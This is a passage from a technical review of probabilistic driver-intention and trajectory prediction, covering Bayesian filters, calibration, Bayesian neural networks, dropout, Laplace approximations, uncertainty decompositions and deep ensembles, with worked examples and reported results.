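The probabilities in such a model are only as good as its independence assumptions. Suppose 10% of cars in some situation change lanes, which is odds of 1 to 9. The model then receives three observations: the car has moved towards the lane line, its sideways speed has risen, and its heading has turned. Each is four times as likely before a lane change as otherwise. If they are independent given the manoeuvre, the odds become

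1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

or a probability of 88%. But one gust of wind could have produced all three. If they are really a single signal measured three times, the factor of four applies once, the odds are 4/9, and the right answer is 31%. Every table in the model may be correct and the result still far too confident, because an arrow is missing.

The same thing happens over time. At 25 measurements per second, a drift that lasts half a second appears in about a dozen measurements, and a simple filter multiplies the odds at each one. The prediction step limits this somewhat. If there are two possible intentions and each persists with a probability of 90% per step, an endless series of four-to-one observations cannot raise the probability above about 96%, whereas with a persistence of 100% it would approach certainty. A better remedy is to add the missing arrows to the network. Lefèvre and colleagues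 did this for speed by making it depend on the previous speed as well as on the driver's intention, so a car that continues as before does not count as full new evidence each time.

### A recursive filter for lane changes

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways in daylight and sunshine. The filter gives the probabilities that a car will keep its lane, change left or change right within a chosen time, usually four seconds. Its main version uses 16 inputs: the car's lengthwise and sideways speed and acceleration, and the distance and relative speed of each of six neighbouring vehicles. This version doesn't use indicator lights.

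Kılınç and colleagues compared two ways of estimating P(o_t | m_t). The first fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the observations for each manoeuvre. The second trains a classifier made of many small decision trees to estimate P(m_t | o_t), then divides each manoeuvre's probability by its share of the training data. By Bayes' theorem, this gives P(o_t | m_t) up to a factor that is the same for every manoeuvre and cancels out. The transition probabilities come from counts in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumptions will hold only approximately, since each observation also depends on the ones before it.

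They trained on 12,546 vehicle tracks and evaluated on about 480 cases, one third for each intention, averaging over three random draws. For comparison they used a simple threshold on sideways speed, the same decision trees without a filter, decision trees that receive several past frames at once, and published results for a transformer. The accuracies in percent were:

| Seconds ahead | Transformer | Filter with decision trees | Filter with Gaussian mixtures |
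|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 87.8 | 91.8 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 83.9 | 89.2 | 80.6 |

The transformer's figures come from a different sample of highD, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. Decision trees were also about as accurate without the filter as with it, but the filter made the predictions steadier. With it, the predicted manoeuvre changed from frame to frame about a third less often than with decision trees that used several past frames. The filter also gave correct, uninterrupted warnings of more lane changes, at lead times of up to about three seconds.

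Before any correction, the expected calibration error for "will change lanes" was 9.3 percentage points with the Gaussian mixtures and 5.6 with the decision trees. Some of the errors were underestimates. When the decision-tree version gave a lane change a probability between 20% and 40%, changes were considerably more frequent than predicted. Isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with a value from a rising step function fitted to held-out cases, was the best of three corrections. It reduced the errors to 3.6 and 2.2 points and hardly affected accuracy. With so few test cases, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably show an error of one to three points by chance.

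These figures apply to a test set in which two thirds of the cases are lane changes, a much higher share than on an ordinary stretch of motorway. If a model calibrated for the test set gives a lane change a probability of 80%, the odds are 4:1, twice the test set's overall odds of 2:1. Where only 10% of cases are lane changes, the same evidence would double the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. A filter that looked well calibrated in the test could therefore issue many false warnings on the road unless it accounts for how common lane changes are there.

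To imitate poor sensing, Kılınç and colleagues deleted the data on neighbouring vehicles at random, either frame by frame or in bursts that lasted a second on average. The balanced accuracy, which is the average share of correct answers over the three intentions, was as follows at four seconds (in percent):

| Model and treatment of missing data | Nothing missing | 40% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
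| Decision trees, last known value kept | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Decision trees, neighbour treated as absent | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Gaussian mixtures, missing values left out | 89.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Gaussian mixtures, no neighbour data at all | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

A Gaussian mixture can handle a missing value exactly by integrating over its possible values, but a decision tree needs a number in its place. Entering "no car there" for "unknown" lowered performance by 2.3 points at the highest rate of missing data. The Gaussian mixtures improved when data went missing, which is more a sign that they handle 16 inputs at once poorly than that they are robust.

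The test was also fairly gentle, because it left intact the data on the car's own motion, which matter most for the forecast, and because the decision trees had trained on data with similar gaps. When the researchers removed the car's own motion too, the Gaussian version fell to about 65% without a filter, and filtering over the previous 3.2 seconds brought it back to around 85%. These results cover only missing data on familiar motorways. The study did not test the filter or its calibration on other roads.

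### Neural classifiers of intention

Most recent intention predictors do not use a graphical model. Instead, a neural network takes a track or a video and returns one softmax output per manoeuvre. Researchers often call these outputs probabilities. They sum to one, but they need not match observed frequencies, especially on inputs far from the training data.

*Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (Bonyani, Rahmanian and Jahangard, 2021) is a typical case. The network uses video of the driver and the road from two cameras to choose among driving straight, two turns and two lane changes. It labelled 90 of 91 test videos correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%. One error is too few to judge whether a stated probability of 90% can be trusted, and Bonyani and colleagues scored only the chosen labels, as is common. The four usual metrics that Fang and colleagues list in their survey of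 intention prediction are accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which all count right and wrong labels and so penalize a wrong label equally whether its stated probability was 51% or 99%.

### Tests on other datasets

De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, took the transformer design from the comparison above and trained it on motorway recordings from Germany or Hong Kong. It predicts lane changes up to four seconds ahead from one second of positions. Since Hong Kong drives on the left, they mirrored its data. The accuracies in percent were:

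| Training data | Tested in Germany | Tested in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4 | 71.9 |
| Hong Kong | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Both | 86.3 | 76.0 |

On the same test set, training only on data from the other place lowered the score moderately, by 3.5 points in Germany and 3.7 in Hong Kong, and training on data from both places removed the loss. The drop from 85.4% to 71.9% in the paper's abstract is larger because it compares different test sets, and the Hong Kong set was harder for every version of the model.

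German traffic was faster, so De Cristofaro and colleagues repeated the test with only cars travelling at 20 to 30 metres per second. They conclude that speed does not explain the drop in accuracy, but the new results are less clear, because the drop from training on foreign data grew to 7.4 points in Germany and shrank to 0.8 in Hong Kong. They did not measure calibration, so it is unknown whether the transformer's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

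There is some evidence on calibration for pedestrians. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) trained eleven predictors on one dataset and tested them on another, using dashcam video from PIE and from a small and a large version of JAAD. Performance fell in every case except when predictors trained on the large version of JAAD were tested on the small version, which the large version contains. Some predictors did worse than random guesses based only on the share of pedestrians who cross.

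They then tried several ways of estimating the uncertainty of one of the predictors, a video network called I3D. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets. In the first column, each network was tested on the dataset it was trained on. In the second, the forecast is the average of the forecasts from three networks, one trained on each dataset.

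| Method | Same dataset | Average of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Probability distribution over last-layer weights | 7.0 | 4.2 |

Dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off, helped on familiar data but made no difference in the mixed test. Temperature scaling, a correction fitted to familiar data, was the best method there but the worst in the mixed test. Only the distribution over the last layer's weights did clearly better in the second column, but this is weak evidence because it is one result on three small datasets.

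Averaging did not help the ordinary network overall. Its calibration error fell from 14.3 to 8.0 points on the small version of JAAD but about doubled on PIE, from 2.6 to 5.3. Its AUROC for predicting who would cross also dropped on PIE, from 72% to 64%.

This result is weak evidence about deep ensembles, because their members normally all train on the same data. It is also weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar data, because one of the three networks had always trained on the test dataset. Gesnouin and colleagues show more firmly that calibration can differ widely between predictors that rank pedestrians about equally well. On the large version of JAAD, with the same kind of averaging, two of the eleven predictors had AUROCs of 70% and 71% but calibration errors of 3 and 22 points.

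### From intention to trajectory

An intention forecast becomes a trajectory forecast through a sum over manoeuvres:

p(path | x) = Σ P(m | x) · p(path | x, m)

Here x is again the predictor's input. The manoeuvre probabilities are the weights of a mixture, so any error in them carries over to the trajectory forecast. If double counting has raised the probability of a lane change from 31% to 88%, the forecast assigns 88% probability to paths into the next lane, however accurately the model predicts those paths.

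A manoeuvre that is not on the list has no term in the sum. At the T-junction with "turns left" and "turns right", a U-turn gets only the probability density in the tails of the other two manoeuvres. If the U-turn takes the car 20 metres from the nearest listed path, and the stated standard deviation is 2 metres, the negative log-likelihood is 50 higher than it would be on that path. The lists are short in practice. Fang and colleagues note that most datasets lack safety-critical types such as driving against the traffic, and the paths in the network of Lefèvre and colleagues cover only permitted manoeuvres. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) kept its three classes distinct by removing vehicles that changed lanes in both directions within the forecast period, which would include a car that starts to overtake and then swerves back.

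The probabilities also do not show that a manoeuvre is missing from the list, because they add up to one over the list whatever the car does. Suppose left and right are equally likely beforehand, and the observed position has a density of 0.4 under "left" and 0.1 under "right". The update gives left 80%. If the densities are 0.0004 and 0.0001, because the car is somewhere neither manoeuvre would take it, the update again gives 80%. The normalising constant Z_t is a thousand times smaller in the second case, which is a warning sign. A filter with Gaussian mixtures computes Z_t, but dividing by it removes this sign from the final probabilities. The decision-tree version of Kılınç and colleagues does not compute Z_t, because it works only with ratios between the manoeuvres.

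A model can also predict intentions without a predefined list of manoeuvres. Zyner, Worrall and Nebot (2018), in *Naturalistic Driver Intention and Path Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks*, recorded more than 23,000 vehicles at five roundabouts in Sydney and trained a network to output a mixture of Gaussians for each future position. A clustering step then groups the mixtures into a few candidate paths and ranks them by probability. A U-turn around the roundabout can therefore appear as a separate path if the recordings contain enough examples.

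## Bayesian neural networks: uncertainty about the weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. At the junction with the tram line, two networks that fitted the recordings equally well forecast positions 8 metres apart. A Bayesian neural network keeps both, along with every other setting of the weights that the recordings leave plausible, and combines their forecasts:

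p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Here D is the training data and W is one complete setting of the weights. p(y | x, W) is the forecast for scene x from the network with those weights, and p(W | D), called the posterior, is the plausibility of that network given the training data. The integral averages the forecasts, with networks that fit the training data well counting for more. If two equally plausible networks give the car a 90% and a 20% chance of stopping before the tracks, the combined forecast is 55%.

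The integral averages probabilities. If one network forecasts a left turn and another a right turn, the result has two modes with a probability of 50% each. Averaging the coordinates instead would again give the straight path off the road.

### Why the average needs an approximation

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / Z

where p(W), the prior, is the plausibility of the weights before any data, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Ordinary training already deals with the numerator. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, point out that the usual training loss is minus its logarithm. The fit to the data corresponds to p(D | W), and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Training looks for the peak of the posterior and discards the rest.

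Z is hard to compute because it sums the numerator over every possible setting of the weights. The smallest transformer in the *ControlledShifts* experiments had 1.5 million weights. If each weight could take only two values, the number of combinations would still have more than 450,000 digits. Even if Z were known, the predictor would have to run once for every plausible network. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(W), draw M networks from it and average their forecasts.

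### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Most often each weight gets its own Gaussian, independent of the others, and training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q / posterior) over networks drawn from q. Since Z only adds a constant to it, training can minimise

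−∫ q(W) log p(D | W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The integral is low when networks drawn from q fit the recordings, and the KL term keeps q close to the prior. A weight that matters for the fit ends up with a small standard deviation, while a weight that the recordings barely constrain keeps roughly its prior standard deviation.

Treating the weights as independent can make the approximate posterior much too narrow. Suppose the recordings nearly fix the sum of two weights but constrain their difference only weakly. In the true posterior, each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The closest independent Gaussians have a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 each, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 1.95 to 0.62. If the forecast in an unfamiliar scene depends on that difference, the predicted uncertainty is too small by a factor of about three.

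### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting by switching off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Normally, all units stay on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed switching units off during prediction as well. The predictor runs T times on the same scene, each time with a different random set of units off, and the T outputs are treated as forecasts from T sampled networks. If each output is a single position, the forecast is the mean of the outputs, and its variance is their variance plus a constant for noise in the data.

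Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises a variational objective like the one above. Their q(W) is a distribution over networks with random columns of the weight matrices set to zero. It approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability model of functions. The method therefore works on any network trained with dropout, without changing the network. Gal and Ghahramani expect the forecast distribution that dropout produces to have many peaks, so a mean and a variance describe it only partly, which matters a good deal for trajectories.

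In one of their tests, networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide had to extrapolate. Far from the data, an ordinary network predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout had an equally poor mean prediction, but with ReLU units the spread of its outputs grew with distance from the data. With tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded. On all ten standard regression datasets tested, Monte Carlo dropout gave the test data a higher likelihood than an earlier variational method.

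The spread of dropout forecasts does not necessarily narrow with more data of the same kind. Suppose a forecast is the sum of 100 units that contribute 0.1 metres each, and each unit stays on with a probability of 90%. The mean is 9 metres, and the standard deviation over dropout runs is 0.1 × √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 metres. If ten thousand more recordings confirm the mean of 9 metres, the standard deviation is still 0.3 metres.

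For a linear network trained on squared error, the average loss under dropout is the squared error of the mean forecast plus the variance that dropout causes. Both terms are averages over the data, so apart from the effect of weight decay, the best weights and the resulting spread are the same for a thousand scenes as for a million with the same mix. A true posterior would be about 30 times narrower with the larger dataset. Training can still affect the spread by making the forecast depend on many weak units instead of a few strong ones. In the carbon dioxide test, tanh networks with dropout rates of 10% and 20% ended up with almost the same uncertainty.

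### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. Near the trained weights, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, and the steeper the bowl, the more closely the data determine the weights. For a single weight w with trained value ŵ and curvature h, the loss is about L(ŵ) + ½h(w − ŵ)². The posterior is proportional to the exponential of minus the loss, so it is approximately a Gaussian with variance 1/h. For many weights, h becomes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its inverse is the covariance matrix Σ of q.

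Suppose one unit responds to tram tracks, and its weight is the number of metres by which tracks shift the forecast. The weight decay implies a prior standard deviation of 2 metres, and ordinary noise in the positions is 0.5 metres. The prior adds 1/2² = 0.25 to the curvature, and each training scene with tracks adds 1/0.5² = 4. With n such scenes, the weight's standard deviation is 1/√(0.25 + 4n):

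| Training scenes with tram tracks | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 metres |
| 10 | 0.16 metres |
| 1,000 | 0.016 metres |

The unit stays off in scenes without tracks, so these scenes add no curvature, and even a million of them would leave the figure at 2 metres. Their forecasts also do not depend on this weight, so the extra uncertainty appears only in scenes with tracks. A Bayesian neural network should behave this way under distribution shift, but it can do so only if it has a unit that responds to tracks. If the deeper layers have discarded the information about tracks, no weight carries the uncertainty.

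The 2 metres in the first row come entirely from the prior. Engineers usually set weight decay to prevent overfitting, or tune it on validation data, rather than basing it on evidence about how people drive near trams. With the same recordings, a weight decay setting that implied 0.2 metres would reduce the predictor's uncertainty at the junction to a tenth. It is also hard to see how to express "drivers usually stop for trams" as a distribution over millions of weights.

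The full Hessian of a network with 1.5 million weights has more than two trillion entries. Diagonal approximations ignore all interactions between weights, and Kronecker-factored ones keep a compressed version of the interactions within each layer. Daxberger and colleagues recommend the second kind, applied to the last layer only, with all earlier layers fixed. The last layer's input is a vector of features φ(x), and for a Gaussian forecast the variance is then

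φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x) + σ²

with the epistemic part first and the ordinary noise σ² after it. Open software for this exists, including Daxberger and colleagues' own library and *laplax* (2025). The methods differ considerably in what they cost:

| Method | Extra work before use | Work for each forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A new training run with about twice as many parameters | One run per sampled network |
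| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already trains with dropout | One run per random set of units |
| Laplace, all weights | An approximate Hessian of the whole network | One run per sample, or one run plus derivatives for all weights |
| Laplace, last layer | A small Hessian | One run plus a small matrix product |

Gal and Ghahramani found that ten dropout runs were enough for a reasonable estimate. If a predictor takes 20 milliseconds per run, ten runs take 200 milliseconds in sequence, or need ten times the computing power in parallel. Daxberger and colleagues measured almost no overhead for last-layer Laplace, while variational inference required several times as much computation for both training and prediction.

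### Last-layer methods in use

Daxberger and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured their confidence on images from other datasets, where it ought to be low:

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC for detecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Variational inference | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default version | 69.0% | 92.2% |
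| Last-layer Laplace, version most robust to shift | 55.7% | 92.4% |

The Laplace versions lowered confidence by 7 and 20 points, to more appropriate levels, but hardly changed the AUROC, so they were no better than the ordinary network at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The most robust version was slightly worse calibrated on familiar images. On five datasets with real shifts, such as satellite images from new countries and tissue slides from new hospitals, the default version was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and about as good as temperature scaling.

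Last-layer methods can be too confident about scenes that lie between two clusters of training data. Suppose the training recordings come from city streets at 30 kilometres per hour and motorways at 110, and the car is now on a country road at 70. The epistemic standard deviation, √(φᵀΣφ), behaves like the length of a vector, and the average of two vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. If the features at 70 are midway between those at 30 and 110, and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres at both of those speeds, it cannot exceed 0.3 metres at 70, even though there are no training data there. Real features usually don't change linearly with speed, so the standard deviation can exceed this limit, but nothing in the method ensures that it rises.

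The Laplace approximation also covers only the weights near one solution. A predictor that mostly extends past motion and one that follows the lanes may fit the recordings equally well with very different weights, and a Gaussian around one would miss the other. Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but found that it mattered less in practice than one might expect.

*Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (2022) replaces the last layer of Trajectron++, an existing trajectory predictor, with a Bayesian linear regression whose posterior changes as the vehicle observes agents in a new environment. In the tram example, the standard deviation would fall from 2 metres on arrival to 0.16 metres after the vehicle had watched ten cars cross the tracks. The uncertainty about the weights determines how fast the predictor learns from the new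 observations, which is arguably more useful than only issuing a warning. The paper reports efficient transfer to settings substantially different from those in training.

*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) applies Laplace's method to the trajectories of a diffusion model instead of its weights. A diffusion model turns random noise into a path step by step. The method finds each peak in the density of future paths and fits a Gaussian to the curvature there. The result is a mixture with a mean and a spread for each peak, which is convenient for a planner. But because the weights stay fixed, the spread describes the futures that one network predicts and doesn't show whether another network would predict the same ones.

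### Two ways to split the uncertainty

With several sampled networks, the predictor can estimate how much of its uncertainty is epistemic. Let each network forecast a position with mean m and variance v. The average squared position for that network is v + m², so over all networks the total variance is

E[v + m²] − (E[m])² = E[v] + Var[m]

The mean of the variances is the aleatoric part, since it would remain even if we knew which network was right. The variance of the means is the epistemic part.

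The other split uses entropy, the negative log-likelihood that a forecast expects of itself. It is zero for a certain outcome and ln 2 = 0.69 for an even choice between two. Let p_W be one network's forecast and p̄ the average over all of them. Writing log p̄ as log p_W − log(p_W / p̄) and averaging gives

H[p̄] = E[H[p_W]] + E[KL(p_W ‖ p̄)]

Total entropy is therefore the expected entropy of the single networks, which counts as aleatoric, plus the average divergence of each network from the common forecast. The divergence term equals the mutual information between the outcome and the weights: how much one would learn about which network is right by seeing what the car does. At the T-junction, three very different sets of networks produce the same averaged forecast of 50% left and 50% right:

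| Sampled networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half say 80/20, half say 20/80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Half are certain of left, half of right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the top row, the networks' predictions agree, as they should after training on many recordings of the junction, and all of them show the turn as uncertain. In the bottom row, each network makes a confident prediction, but the predictions contradict one another.

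### Variance and multimodal futures

Variance works in these three cases because networks that assign different probabilities to the turns also predict different mean positions. It fails when the networks predict different modes but the same mean. Suppose the road also continues straight on. Half the networks assign all probability to driving straight, and the other half assign equal probability to a left and a right turn, 10 metres to either side. Every network predicts a mean position of zero, so the variance of the means is zero and the whole variance of 50 square metres counts as aleatoric, even though the two groups make opposite predictions about whether the car will turn. The total entropy is 1.04 and the expected entropy is 0.35, so the mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value for two equally weighted groups.

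*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) states that the variance split roughly tracks mutual information when each forecast is nearly Gaussian with a similar spread, but not when forecasts are multimodal. For this reason, Distelzweig and colleagues chose entropy for trajectories.

Mutual information has the opposite weakness, because it ignores distance. If two networks give forecasts half a metre apart, each with an uncertainty of only 5 centimetres, the mutual information is again about 0.69. That is as high as when one network forecasts left and the other right, although a planner could ignore a half-metre difference. The variance of the means, by contrast, is only 0.06 square metres.

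### Estimates from driving data

The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, so Distelzweig and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They fit a mixture to each network's predicted final positions and draw the same number of points from every mixture. For the total entropy, they pool the points and average −log p̄ over them. For the expected entropy, they average −log p_W over each network's own points and then over the networks. The mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy. With M equally weighted networks, it cannot exceed ln M in any scene, so the limit is 1.10 for the three networks they used.

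They applied this to three predictors on nuScenes, with three random dropout masks each, and measured how closely the total uncertainty followed the prediction error (minADE over five trajectories). The figures are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation:

| Predictor | Single network | Three dropout masks |
|---|---|---|
| PGP | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| LAformer | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| LaPred | 0.15 | 0.21 |

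Dropout improved the correlation for all three, though even a correlation of 0.37 means that the uncertainty accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error. Part of the gain may also come from the way the researchers selected the five trajectories, which differed between single networks and groups of networks and affects the error itself. The epistemic part alone had correlations of 0.21 to 0.28. It correlated more strongly with the error than the aleatoric part did for LaPred, but less strongly for the other two.

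Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, use the variance split instead. Their predictor, X-TRACK, takes three seconds of motion from highD, a dataset of German motorway recordings, and predicts the next five seconds without a map. At each time step it outputs one Gaussian for the car's acceleration and one for its turning rate, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions. In the dropout version, each of M runs produces N sampled trajectories. The aleatoric covariance is the covariance within each run, averaged over the runs, and the epistemic covariance is the covariance of the M mean trajectories.

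A Gaussian suits a car that stays in its lane better than one that might change lanes, because the mean of the two outcomes lies near the lane line. Chugh and Dorn draw a new acceleration at every step, which narrows the spread of predicted positions. If the acceleration had a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared and a driver held the same deviation for five seconds, the final position would have a standard deviation of 12.5 metres. With independent draws every 0.2 seconds, most of the deviations cancel and the figure falls to 2.9 metres. Chugh and Dorn then use held-out data to rescale the regions predicted from the covariances to the desired coverage.

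### The dispute over mutual information

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) objects that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Suppose a predictor knows nothing about a T-junction and treats every probability of a left turn, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. One would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be the highest possible, but its mutual information is only 0.19, or 28% of the total uncertainty. That is about the same as when half the networks give a left turn an 80% chance and the other half give it 20%. Mutual information is highest when half the networks are certain of left and half are certain of right, although these networks have ruled out every probability in between. It also changes when the plausible probabilities shift without spreading out. For example, it is higher when they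 run from 45% to 85% than when they run from 30% to 70%.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts can be added. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of networks that may all be wrong, so it depends on what the model doesn't know. When they enlarged the training sets of image classifiers, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less noisy. The split also varied with the approximation method. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on shapes closer and closer to squares. The added uncertainty was mostly epistemic under the Laplace approximation but mainly aleatoric under a deep ensemble. A planner that slows down only for epistemic uncertainty would have reacted to the Laplace estimate but not to the ensemble's.

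One answer is to measure the variance of the stated probabilities instead, as *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes. This is the variance of the chance of a left turn, not of positions in metres, and it stays the same when the range moves from 30–70% to 45–85%. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a measure of this type because it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. That claim is too strong, because the measure still ranks conflict above ignorance, as *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* acknowledges. The variance is 0.25 when half the networks are certain of a left turn and half of a right turn, but only 0.08 when every probability is equally plausible.

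*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that if epistemic uncertainty means the amount by which unlimited new data would lower the entropy, mutual information is only an estimate of it, and often a poor one when data are scarce. In the paper's simulations, mutual information better estimated how much the next observation would reveal about the weights. This may explain why it works well for choosing which data to label, a task in which it beat total entropy. On this view, mutual information is better suited to choosing scenes for the next round of training than to measuring the predictor's epistemic uncertainty for a planner.

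*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses mutual information despite its drawbacks, citing its theoretical basis and its record in detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Young's construction, where the training data never reveal the hidden bit, exact mutual information correctly classifies the uncertainty as epistemic. It stays at ln 2 however much training data there is, and the aleatoric part stays at zero. The approximations used in practice may not reproduce this result.

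Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive both splits from one principle. The entropy split follows from scoring forecasts by log-likelihood and the variance split from scoring them by squared error, so the choice between them should depend on which errors matter to the user. Besides disagreement and average entropy, their decomposition has a third term for the gap between the averaged forecast and reality. If roadworks missing from the map force every car to turn right, and all sampled networks still give a right turn a 50% probability, the disagreement is zero and the average entropy is the same as it would be without the roadworks. The whole error is in the third term, which nobody can calculate without observing what the cars do.

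## Deep ensembles: disagreement among separately trained networks

A deep ensemble also averages the forecasts of several networks, but engineers train each network separately instead of drawing it from an approximate posterior. Each network, or member, starts from its own random weights, so training usually leads to a different solution. The members' forecasts are then close on familiar streets but may differ by metres at the junction with the tram line. Engineers use the size of this disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

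### The algorithm

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the method its standard form:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, such as a mean and a variance, and a loss that scores the whole distribution, such as the negative log-likelihood.
2. Create M copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
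3. Train each copy on the whole dataset, in its own random order and independently of the others.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their distributions with equal weights:

p(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

The method has no explicit posterior and weights every member equally, however well it fits the data. Bagging, an older technique, varies the members by training each on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random initial weights and random ordering of the training data created enough variety. An optional step in their method, adding copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss, helped on some datasets but not others.

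The choice of loss also affects how well an ensemble estimates uncertainty. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, the spread of predictions from five networks trained on squared error estimated the uncertainty less well than a variance learned with the likelihood loss. Combining five networks trained with the likelihood loss improved the estimate further, especially far from the points.

Suppose three networks forecast that a car will be 10, 12 and 14 metres further along the road, each with a variance of 1 square metre. The mean of the mixture is 12 metres, and its variance splits as in the previous section:

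- aleatoric part, the mean of the variances: (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1
- epistemic part, the variance of the means: [(−2)² + 0² + 2²] / 3 = 2.67
- total: 3.67

The total standard deviation is 1.9 metres, almost twice what any member predicts. But with only three networks, dividing the sum of squared deviations from their mean by three recovers, on average, just two thirds of the variance among networks trained this way. With five networks, the equivalent calculation recovers 80%.

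For convenience, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This makes little difference when the forecasts are 10, 12 and 14 metres. At the tram junction, where two forecasts are 8 metres apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the Gaussian peaks halfway between them, where both networks assign almost no probability. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the negative log-likelihood is 2.8 under the Gaussian and 0.9 under the mixture.

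The mixture also limits the damage from a bad member. Its density is at least 1/M of the best member's, so its negative log-likelihood is at most ln M above that member's, which is 0.7 for two networks and 1.6 for five. In the tram example, the wrong network alone would score 128. But this protection depends on at least one member being close to the truth.

A few networks provide most of the benefit. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a negative log-likelihood of 0.959 with one network, 0.867 with two, 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, so adding the second network produced more than half of the total gain. *Pedestrian Trajectory Forecasting Using Deep Ensembles Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Nayak, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for pedestrian trajectories, with values of −0.335 for one network, −0.377 for three and −0.379 for five.

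Nayak and colleagues also drew an ellipse extending one standard deviation around each forecast position. A two-dimensional Gaussian has 1 − e^(−1/2) = 39% of its probability inside that ellipse. The ellipse contained the true position in about 63% of cases for ensembles of three or five and 45% for a single network. By this standard the single network was better calibrated, and the ensembles' ellipses were too wide for their typical errors. Nayak and colleagues count the higher figure as an improvement, and it does suggest that the ensembles' forecasts were closer to the truth, since their ellipses were about the same size or smaller.

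### Combining forecasts with several modes

When each ensemble member predicts several weighted trajectories, the equal-weight mixture pools all the trajectories and divides each weight by M, the number of members. Pooling preserves the predicted paths for each turn, whereas averaging their coordinates would produce paths between the turns.

The pool usually has to be reduced, because a planner or benchmark accepts only a few trajectories. Keeping those with the largest weights can discard a likely maneuver. Suppose three networks each assign 55% to a left turn and 45% to a right turn, with slightly different paths. The pool then holds three left turns at about 18% each and three right turns at 15% each, so the top three are all left turns. Merging similar paths before ranking them avoids this.

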